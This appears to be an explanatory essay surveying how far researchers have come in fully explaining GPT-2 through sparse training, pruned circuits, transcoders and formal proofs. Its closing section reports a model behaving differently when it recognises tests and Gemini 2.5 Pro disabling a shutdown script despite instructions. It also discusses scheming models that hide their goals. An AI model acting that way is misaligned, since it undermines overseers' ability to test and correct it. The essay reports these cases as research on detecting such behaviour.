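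Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights adds 14 bits of surprise, comparing a and b in the first four regions adds 4, and their near equality in the other two adds 22. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation needed in training.

This method wouldn't work on a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this counts as a full understanding.

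ARC also found that one neuron in the 432-parameter network approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one, or zero if those are all negative. Four other neurons compute related quantities, such as the largest number when one particular earlier number is left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that gets 99% accuracy.

ARC doesn't present this as a successful explanation, though many papers probably would, because most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections that it hasn't explained, and it hasn't dealt with the errors in its approximations. The handmade network shows one way to do the task, but most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. Most importantly, ARC can't use what it knows to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. It has set this as a public challenge and would regard a method that matches sampling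 as a major breakthrough.

An accuracy estimate is a single number, so it could be correct without telling a person much about how the network handles a particular list. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. It also argues that understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. GPT-2 small has about 288,000 times as many parameters as the network that ARC couldn't explain.

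## How close do models trained with sparse weights come?

All the explanations of GPT-2 so far start from a model that OpenAI trained without regard for interpretability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons or channels.

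### Training with mostly zero weights

The models have roughly GPT-2's architecture, but most are wider, with 2,048 residual channels, and their attention heads have 16 channels instead of 64. After every training step, the researchers keep the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start by keeping all the weights and gradually keep fewer over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again after a later step, so training also determines which connections remain. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. In most places in the network, the researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations.

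The part that stays dense is a table that adds a score for every possible next token, based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but its function is easy to understand. Because of the table, the sparse weights don't have to learn which tokens often follow each other.

The training text was Python code generated by other OpenAI models, and some of it was deliberately simple and repetitive. These models therefore have a much narrower task than GPT-2.

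### Finding a circuit by pruning

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. These are four of them:

| Situation | Choice |
|---|---|
| The end of a string | Single or double quote |
| The end of a row in a list | One closing bracket or two, depending on the nesting |
| A variable defined earlier | ".add" if it is a set, "+=" if it is a string |
| A line with "while True" or "return True" | Colon or new line |

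For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it. A node here is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single point where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. The search works as follows:

1. Give every node a number between −1 and 1. The node stays if its number is above zero, and this applies to all prompts and all token positions.
2. Replace the activation of every other node with its mean over the pretraining text.
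3. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to reduce the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node that stays. Switching a node on or off gives no usable gradient, so the researchers use the gradient of a smooth curve instead.
4. Keep just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%, while a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The researchers ran 256 searches with different settings for each model and task. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled in general.

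### How one model closes a string

After an opening bracket and a double quote, as in print("hello, the model should eventually close the string with a double quote. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. It works like this:

1. In this vocabulary, the opening bracket and quote form a single token. Its embedding uses one residual channel for a single quote and another for a double quote.
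2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. Neuron 985 is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. Neuron 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. Each neuron writes to its own residual channel, and the information stays there, at the position of the opening quote, until layer 10.
4. Head 82 in layer 10 uses the detector as its key, through channel 1, and the type as its value, through channel 0.
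5. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the position with a large key, which is the opening quote.
6. The head copies the type into residual channel 83 at the last token. A positive value favours a closing double quote and a negative value favours a single one.

The totals are consistent with counting two reads, two neurons and two writes in the MLP, and two reads, one query, one key, one value and one write in the head. Four edges would lead into the neurons and two out of them, two would lead into the key and value, and one would lead out of the head.

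This account is far more specific than that of any head in the Mary-and-John circuit, since it covers every channel involved and what each connection does. Gao and colleagues also looked at these nodes on ordinary pretraining text and found that only some keep the same meaning there. Channel 83 is one of the best examples of a node that does. The head's output to it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though the researchers acknowledge that they picked this example because it was so clean.

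Treating the query as constant is a simplification on other text. Setting the query to zero everywhere raised the pretraining loss by 0.000147 per token, while setting it to a constant raised the loss by 0.000026, so the constant accounts for about 82% of what the query contributes. The circuit also uses only 9 of the 41 edges of the two neurons and the key and value channels. An account of what these components do on all text would have to explain the other 32.

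A second circuit shows that this kind of explanation can predict mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model uses one head to average an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens and a later head to check whether the average is high enough. If each open bracket counts as 1, two in 20 tokens average 0.1, but two in 100 tokens average only 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it does, even without any pruning. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can also make it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists.

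This circuit is messier, however. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the researchers left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 edges between them. They interpreted only three of the 20 circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

### Smaller circuits and slower models

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had a similar pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had on average about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The circuits were sufficient by construction, since the search kept whatever was needed to reach the target loss. To test whether they were also necessary, the researchers mean-ablated only the nodes in each circuit, which severely damaged performance on the tasks.

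Part of the sixteenfold difference comes from counting edges. Ten channels and ten neurons have 100 edges between them in a dense model, but only about 10 in a model that keeps one weight in ten. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to explain, but a circuit can have fewer edges without having fewer nodes.

The string-closing circuit is also unusually small. The axis for average circuit size runs from about 500 to 4,000 edges on the chart that compares it with pretraining loss. The averages are geometric means, which give less weight to very large circuits. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505.

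Using fewer nonzero weights in a model of the same size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more possible positions for those weights and fewer of them per neuron. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this as a challenge.

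Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. GPUs are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered among the weights save little computation. Gao and colleagues think that better software could help, but that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

I don't think compute is the main obstacle for a model like GPT-2 small. By my rough estimate, training a dense model of that size on 10 billion tokens takes about five hours on one modern GPU. Using a thousand times as much compute would take seven months on one GPU, or less than a week on 64. I'm less sure that a sparse model that handled general English as well as GPT-2 would still have circuits a person could read. When leogao announced the work, he said the main hope was to eventually train a fully interpretable model at the level of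 GPT-3. Daniel Kokotajlo replied by asking how the method would scale, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Bridges to an existing model

A sparse model that performs as well as GPT-2 could still work differently inside. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges to an existing dense one. Each attention block and each MLP has a bridge before it, with an encoder that turns the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

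Besides the usual prediction loss, training includes three further terms:

- The error when each bridge translates activations from one model to the other.
- The KL divergence from the dense model's predictions when a run starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one.
- The same divergence when a run starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

Ideally, any mixture of sparse and dense blocks would give the right output. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 possible mixtures. Training covers only the mixtures that switch once between sparse and dense.

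The researchers tried this on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse partner, they found a channel that represents quote type, changed it from double to single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change from "return True" to "while True" made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

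These results are preliminary, and they show only that the translated directions can control the dense model. The dense model might not normally use these directions in the same way, as with the misleading directions that DAS found in GPT-2. Explaining GPT-2 through a sparse partner would require showing that the partner's connections also match steps inside GPT-2.

### Coverage and the strength of the test

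The sparse circuits improve on the Mary-and-John circuit because their units are much smaller, but they cover only a small part of what the models do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* says that large parts of the models' computation "remain uninterpreted".

Gao and colleagues are also clear that mean ablation isn't enough. They write that full confidence in the circuits would require some variant of causal scrubbing, and that their circuits don't fully meet that standard. They consider two of its demands:

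- Activations with the same meaning should be interchangeable. The researchers tested a version of this by allowing each node only two values, one for "off" and one for "on". Some circuits still worked and others didn't. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.
- Irrelevant nodes should be replaceable with their activations on random text. In early experiments, this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

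Their means come from all the pretraining text, which is stricter than using other prompts from the same task. Swapping activations between matched prompts would have missed some necessary parts. For example, in the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping between them can't reveal the nodes that copy the name.

They also argue that mean ablation probably doesn't make circuits look much better than they are, because unusual activations should harm performance far more often than they help. This is plausible for a random set of nodes. But pruning searches through an enormous number of sets and keeps one that performs well, so it could easily find one where the unusual activations help.

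### Circuits that the model doesn't use

A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiment in 2026 and found evidence of exactly this problem. The new models were trained on simple English stories, and there were three tasks:

- Choose "he" or "she" to match a name.
- Choose "him" or "her" in a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged".
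- End a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks, even though this researcher counted nodes instead of edges. On the third task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. But four further findings suggest that they don't always describe what the model does:

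1. Pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task. The researcher asked for "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit with about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the nonsense circuit was larger, but still very small.
2. A circuit could leave out an important attention pattern. In the original model, one head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned model had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.
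3. Nodes could change their meaning. One node was active on male names in the original model and on female names in the pruned one. Another detected questions only after pruning.
4. Circuits could fail where the model succeeds. In the "him" or "her" task, the two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore use the first name, or take the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that gave it a probability near zero.

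I think the fourth result is the most damaging. These circuits passed the test on the prompts used to find them, but they implement a different rule from the model's. Rerunning the search with another random seed could also give a circuit with the opposite behaviour.

The circuits are small partly because of normalisation. As in self-repair, the final normalisation enlarges whatever is left in the residual stream, so a few nodes can affect the logits as much as many did before. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They also handled names of the same gender better in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

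Unlike OpenAI's study, the replication used zero ablation for these tests because it gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suggested that mean ablation may have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. So the findings don't prove that OpenAI's circuits are wrong, particularly the few that its researchers checked by hand. They also don't show that sparse training is a bad idea, because they concern the pruning method.

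A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar failures, which can happen when a search picks ablations whose effects cancel. The commenter recommended using the random or adversarial ablations from parameter decomposition instead. The researcher had also cited earlier work in which similar pruning gave good results on vision tasks even in a model with random weights. Someone else asked whether that was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a random network contains small networks that can learn a task well. The reply was that the small networks in the earlier work didn't need training, unlike those in the hypothesis.

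### Describing one weight at a time

Another way to study sparse models is to skip the circuits and ask when each weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this on text like each model's training data, without choosing a task first. For each weight they sampled from the MLPs, they did the following:

1. They set the weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most.
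2. They showed these tokens, with up to eight tokens on either side, to a language model. It wrote 100 short Python functions that try to say where the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. They tested each function by turning the weight on only where the function applies, and then only where it doesn't.

The scores are

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the function applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

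inverse = the same, with the weight on only where the function doesn't apply

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If turning it on only where the function applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, the recovery is 80%. If turning it on everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0009, the inverse is 10%. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A function that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically, because otherwise a function described as "always" would get a perfect score.

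The percentages below are shares of the nonzero weights. The last column is stricter because the average score over ten new text samples has to pass reliably.

| Model | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from OpenAI) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (from the replication) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (from the replication) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
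| Dense, general text (Pythia 70M) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the study's abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the results of the easier test. The stricter test lowers all the percentages but makes the advantage of sparse models much clearer. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects pass the stricter test.

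So at least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they count the weights that are zero, which make up 98–99% of the total. A zero weight needs no further explanation, though only the nonzero weights contribute to the model's output.

The true share could be higher, since a short function about nearby tokens can't express an idea like "this phrase refers to a person". Limits on what the function can use can greatly lower its score. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best score was −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function could look back eight tokens. The choice of language model also changed the pass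 rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always had higher rates.

Unlike pruning, this method tests an explicit description on all kinds of text. However, as the researchers point out, it shows when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. It also ablates one weight at a time, so it doesn't show whether all the descriptions together would reproduce the model.

### Making GPT-2's own weights sparse

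Researchers have since tried to get sparse connections without training a new model from scratch. Deleting weights from a trained model may not be enough. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that doing so made a vision model's weights more modular, but not its computation.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

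W ≈ AB

Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way, the number of nonzero weights fell from 85 million to 26.8 million, and the loss on their test text was 3.90. Briefly training the remaining weights lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but took 140 times as many tokens to train.

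The two approaches gave circuits of similar quality on two of four tasks. On the Mary-and-John task and one about Python documentation, ablating the circuits from the sparse-trained model barely hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits weren't necessary. This may not be a fair test of sparse training, because the comparison model lacked the limits on activity that Gao and colleagues used.

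This is closer to an explanation of GPT-2, but the extra training rewarded the model for predicting the next token, not for matching GPT-2, so the model may no longer compute its outputs the way GPT-2 does. The test again used mean ablation, with means taken from prompts for the same task. As in Wang and colleagues' early version, such means can preserve information that every prompt shares.

It is also difficult to tell whether a sparse and a dense model use the same circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained both kinds of model to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The circuits seemed to share most of their attention heads when the researchers used a fixed rule to break ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead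 of heads, the overlap was sometimes close to chance.

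## How much of GPT-2 has been explained so far?

Researchers often use loss recovered to measure how much of a model has been explained, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.3, and using the explanation in its place gives a loss of 3.6.

| Baseline loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (10 − 3.6) / (10 − 3.3) | 95.5% |
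| 5.5 | (5.5 − 3.6) / (5.5 − 3.3) | 86.4% |

The explanation raises the loss by 0.3 in both rows, but this is 4.5% of the gap between baseline and model in the first row and 13.6% in the second.

An explanation can also be measured by the size of the model that would perform equally well. If the loss falls by 0.2 each time a model doubles in size, an explanation that raises the loss by 0.3 undoes one and a half doublings, so it does only as well as a model with 35% of the parameters. GPT-2 small is the smallest model OpenAI released in the series, so someone would first have to train smaller ones for comparison. The larger sizes are easier to test because they can be compared with the smaller released models. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* would be very impressed by explanations of parts of GPT-2 medium that were good enough, if extended to the whole model,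 to match GPT-2 small.

### A small remainder can matter a lot

The sceptics in that debate argue that the pass mark should be very high. Measured against a mean-ablation baseline, GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's performance, because even basic grammar lowers the loss a great deal. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score well while covering only what GPT-2 small can also do. Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, relative to a baseline of single-token or token-pair frequencies, leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5. He put the pass mark for large models at about 99%.

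Nanda took the other side. He argued that GPT-4's advantage probably comes from a few crucial predictions rather than a slight improvement everywhere, and that some of the lost performance may come from the ablation and not from a mistake in the explanation. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the copy-suppression study, added two replies in the comments:

- If the explanation is for a narrow task, performance on all text doesn't matter.
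- The abilities that matter for safety may appear suddenly between one generation of models and the next. An explanation of the newer model could then lose a lot of performance and still compete with the older model.

Someone agreed with Conmy's first point but replied that keeping 80% of a model's score on a task such as programming is probably much harder than recovering 80% of its loss on web text. The first point also can't help with a full explanation of GPT-2, because such an explanation has to cover all text.

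The choice of metric also matters for single heads. One participant guessed that "it does induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of an induction head, but that replacing the head with Python code for strict induction would recover 10–20% of the loss relative to mean ablation.

### The embeddings and the first layer

The embeddings are a natural place to start because no information has moved between positions yet. Someone trying to reverse engineer GPT-2 small by hand began there, working mostly from the weights rather than from example texts.

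The position embedding is fairly simple. In the channels where it is strongest, its values mostly follow either a straight line or a wave as the position goes from 1 to 1,024. The wave repeats twice over that range, with a different offset in each channel.

Keeping only the 60 strongest channels of GPT-2's position embedding, or 8% of that table, left the loss almost unchanged. Setting the token embedding to zero in about 30 of these channels lowered the loss slightly. Training couldn't have produced this improvement, because GPT-2 uses the same token table for embedding and unembedding, and the edit changed only the embedding.

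In the first attention layer, the scores of most heads include a term that rises steadily with position, which favours recent tokens. One head favours the first position instead.

This is a good account of position, but the token embedding has about 49 times as many parameters as the position embedding, and the work gives only examples of its structure, such as a shift from singular to plural that roughly carries over between nouns. The analysis of attention also treats normalisation as a fixed scale, which in one example made the scores 0.5 to 1 too low. An error that is the same for every key doesn't change the output of the softmax, but a similar error would change the output of the nonlinearity in an MLP.

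### The final MLP

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, describes the MLP in layer 11, the last one in the model, using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The account names 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons:

- Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most tokens. Each goes with some aspect of ordinary prose, such as lists or dates and names.
- Five "core" neurons nearly always fire together and favour common words such as "the" and "in". One of them, neuron 2123, is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, often fragments of words.
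- Ten neurons mainly lower the scores of wrong candidates.
- Five respond to the boundaries of paragraphs and clauses.

Balogh writes these roles out as a short program, in which neuron 2123 marks the tokens that need special treatment. Balogh calls the program "diagnostic, not causal" because the neuron indicates what the layer is doing but doesn't control it. Setting the neuron to zero changes the perplexity by less than 0.1%.

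The main test was zero ablation of each group except the consensus neurons:

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.79 | |
| 5 core | 31.86 | +0.2% |
| 10 that lower wrong candidates | 32.20 | +1.3% |
| 5 for boundaries | 31.69 | −0.3% |
| All 20 | 32.44 | +2.1% |

The last row corresponds to an increase in loss of only about 0.02. The separate effects add up to 1.2%, so the groups probably partly compensate for one another. Like the Mary-and-John score, these figures don't depend on the descriptions.

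Balogh claims that the layer often does harm. The MLP raises the average probability of the correct token when at most four consensus neurons are active, but lowers it when five or more are active, which is the case for 89% of tokens. However, the model was trained to reduce the loss, which depends on the logarithm of the probability, so the layer could be useful even where it lowers the average probability. Suppose the MLP changes the probability of the correct token from 0.90 to 0.80 in one place and from 0.01 to 0.05 in another. The average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but the average loss improves from 2.36 to 1.61. With all seven consensus neurons active, the MLP made the correct token the top prediction 7,674 times and displaced it from the top only 3,530 times.

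Balogh calls the other neurons, about 3,040 of them, entangled. To see whether they store facts, Balogh added up their contributions on 160 prompts such as "the capital of France is". The right answer was among the ten tokens with the highest totals on only 18 prompts. For the France prompt, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. Balogh concludes that the layer mostly strengthens or weakens information that attention has already supplied. This may be right about the last layer, but it doesn't explain what each of these neurons does.

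The same approach probably won't work on the other eleven MLPs. Balogh measured how often pairs of neurons fire together, as a share of the tokens on which at least one of them fires. The highest figure among the core neurons was 0.998, but a search of the other layers found no pair above 0.384.

### Choosing a later year

A sensible continuation of "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" is a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons in GPT-2 small lower the logits of earlier years and raise those of later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies the same behaviour with a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the MLPs with features that can each write to several layers.

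The transcoder has 49,152 features in each layer, or 589,824 in total. At that size it has about 3.4 billion weights, 27 times as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers did the following:

1. They built a graph of the features that affect the prediction on one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".
2. For each of the ten highest-scoring tokens, they took the 16 features with the strongest direct effect.
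3. They ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years, and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the logit of every possible ending.

Several features favour large numbers, as expected, but they are less tidy than the neurons. The most influential feature for the ending "18" mainly favours years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 even after 90. Another is active only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and one has an effect only when the starting year is 11, which looks more like a lookup table than a comparison. Another favours small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

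Some features had no obvious connection to comparing years. One favours even numbers after an odd starting year. On ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as on "and" in "pros and cons".

Goodfire suggests that selecting the features with many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The researchers also picked the features they describe by hand and didn't ablate them, so the study can't show how much of the behaviour these features explain. In several cases, the texts that most strongly activate a feature suggest a different role than its effects on the logits do.

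### Replacing every MLP at once

A stricter test of a dictionary is to run the model with all its MLPs replaced and see how well it still predicts text. Many published graphs use a weaker "local" replacement, which copies the attention patterns and normalisation from the original model and includes error nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this local replacement therefore matches the original exactly, however much the transcoder missed.

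Full replacement does much worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in an 18-layer model from Anthropic, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. Goodfire reports a "token accuracy" of 59% for its GPT-2 transcoder without defining the term. It probably means how often the top prediction under full replacement matches GPT-2's own, since GPT-2 small predicts the actual next token correctly only 39% of the time on Balogh's Wikipedia text.

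Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B. They give three approximate scores for both models:

| Score | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.7–0.8 | How closely the transcoder matches the MLP outputs |
| Replacement score | 0.8 | The share of influence from input to output that runs through features and not error nodes |
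| Completeness | 0.95 | The share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes |

None of these is loss recovered, and it is hard to find a published figure for loss recovered with every layer of GPT-2 small replaced by a dictionary. Researchers often replace much less of the model in their comparisons. In one experiment, for example, Yan and colleagues used a transcoder to replace a single matrix in layer 8. Paulo and Belrose limited their natural-language experiment to one MLP because they expected that rewriting every MLP would make the model completely unusable.

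Estimating the missing figure from explained variance would be risky. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and applied a trained linear map to their output. The result matched the MLP outputs less closely than transcoders did, but it preserved the model's predictions better. Part of this advantage may arise because they trained the map partly to preserve the predictions. Still, adding further terms to the map improved the match to the MLP outputs without improving the predictions.

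They also found that much of a dictionary can depend on its random start. When they retrained a dictionary of 32,000 features for one layer from a different random start, about 30% of the features had a close match in the new dictionary. With a million features, about 2% did. These models have a different kind of MLP from GPT-2's, so the numbers may differ for GPT-2. Still, a high loss recovered score wouldn't show that a dictionary's features are the only reasonable ones.

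Replacing every MLP would also leave the attention blocks unexplained.

### A proof about a modified model

Reports of "Verifiable Transformers" in June 2026 could give the impression that someone had proved how part of GPT-2 works. The work behind them is by Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. The July version does contain a proof, but about a different model of the same size, which Somani prepared in four steps:

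1. Train a GPT-2-sized model with simpler functions in place of the softmax in attention and the nonlinearity in the MLPs.
2. Remove all 25 normalisation steps with further training.
3. In two attention heads, replace the queries and keys with short programs that choose where to attend from the tokens and their positions.
4. Retrain only the value and output matrices of those two heads.

The task was to close a string with a single or a double quote. One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections, from the embedding to the first MLP, then to head 7.11, then to the logits. Somani proved four things about this circuit on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

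- It always chooses the right quote mark.
- Changing irrelevant content doesn't change its choice.
- Removing any one of the connections changes the choice on some prompts (640 for each).
- Small changes to the final residual stream never change the choice.

Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to check the first claim. The last claim needs a proof because it covers infinitely many possible changes. If no channel moves by more than ε, the gap between the two logits can shrink by at most ε × Σ|u − v|, where u and v are the unembedding vectors of the two quote marks and the sum runs over the channels. For example, if the gap is 3 and the sum is 150, the choice cannot change for any ε below 0.02. In the real circuit, the smallest such limit on any prompt was about 0.015.

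The model can also do most of the task without the circuit's attention head. With both program heads set to zero, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. This backup route existed before Somani installed the programs. Somani states that the proof doesn't show that the unmodified model has a three-connection circuit and doesn't cover any prompt outside the list.

The proof treats the first MLP as a single node, so it doesn't explain how that MLP's 3,072 neurons represent the type of quote.

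Somani had tried to find exact circuits in the model before replacing any heads. The best small circuit for quotes had 17 connections and was wrong on one of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with square and curly brackets, the only exact circuit needed all 144 heads. Somani also tested a short program meant to describe one of the quote circuits from the work on sparse models. The program agreed with the circuit on every example used to fit it, but an automatic solver found that they disagreed on an input made up of an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark.

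### The results against the five requirements

The table compares these explanations, and two from earlier sections, with the requirements for a full explanation. A dash means the work doesn't meet the requirement or gives no evidence that it does.

| Explanation | Whole model, all text | Small units | Functions stated | A person can follow it | Strong test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John circuit | – | – | For classes of heads | Yes | – |
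| Copy suppression in head 10.7 | – | Partly | Partly | Yes | – |
| Embeddings and first-layer attention | – | Channels | Mainly for position | Yes | – |
| Final MLP (Balogh) | – | Neurons | For 27 of 3,072 | For those 27 | – |
| Later years (Goodfire) | – | Features | For a hand-picked few | Partly | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders (Draye and colleagues) | All MLPs, but not attention | Features | – | – | – |
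| Quote circuit (Somani) | – | – | For the attention rule | Yes | On 1,280 prompts, in a modified model |

Only the transcoders have an entry in the coverage column, and they leave out attention. Draye and colleagues can generate feature descriptions automatically but don't test their accuracy, so that row has no entry for stated functions or for whether a person could follow the whole account. The last column has no entries for GPT-2 itself.

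## Can the standard be met, and is it the right one?

The main reason to want a full explanation of GPT-2 is what it would teach researchers about far more capable systems. People in the field disagree about whether such an explanation is achievable and whether it would be worth the effort.

### Telling hypotheses apart

One of Gao's main arguments in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is that a model's behaviour is often not enough to determine what it is doing. A scheming model, which pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate, could give the same answers as an honest one. Gao compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each run gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

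*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in late 2025, gives a good example of the problem from the other side of the debate. It describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

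At least two explanations are possible. Subtracting the direction may have exposed what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test, or the direction may also have carried concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. Nanda's team considers the second explanation unlikely. The 8% figure isn't enough to tell which is right, but an account of what the direction does inside the model might be.

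In another case, behaviour was enough to explain what the model did. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation was confusion about which instruction took priority, and it always complied once the prompt said that shutdown came first. So Gao's argument is strongest for models that would hide their reasons, and we don't know how common such cases will be.

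### Knowledge that carries over

Gao also expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models, so a safety method that works now may stop working. Developers have a better chance of predicting when it will fail if they know why it works.

The 2023 post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputes that interpretability is good at predicting future systems, because researchers had mostly used it to explain results afterwards. Nanda's team agrees that much of the field's work doesn't transfer well. They suggest that people who expect very different systems should study topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as superposition.

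This seems right for GPT-2. Self-repair occurs in several families of models, but the list of name mover heads applies only to GPT-2 small. A full explanation would therefore help with future systems mainly through the methods and general patterns researchers found while producing it. Gao similarly thinks better metrics could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, from which researchers would learn a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2, and that they might find recurring motifs along the way. He accepts that sparse training can't itself scale to the most capable models.

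Finally, Gao argues that the field has good feedback, because researchers can measure progress and are nowhere near the top of the scale. But room for improvement doesn't make a metric informative. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved scores such as loss recovered at a given sparsity. They say they learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could give an interpretable account of any activation. They didn't know how to interpret an error that was lower but still not zero. Gao's proposed metrics are less open to this criticism because they test the descriptions themselves.

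### When a model learns to avoid the detector

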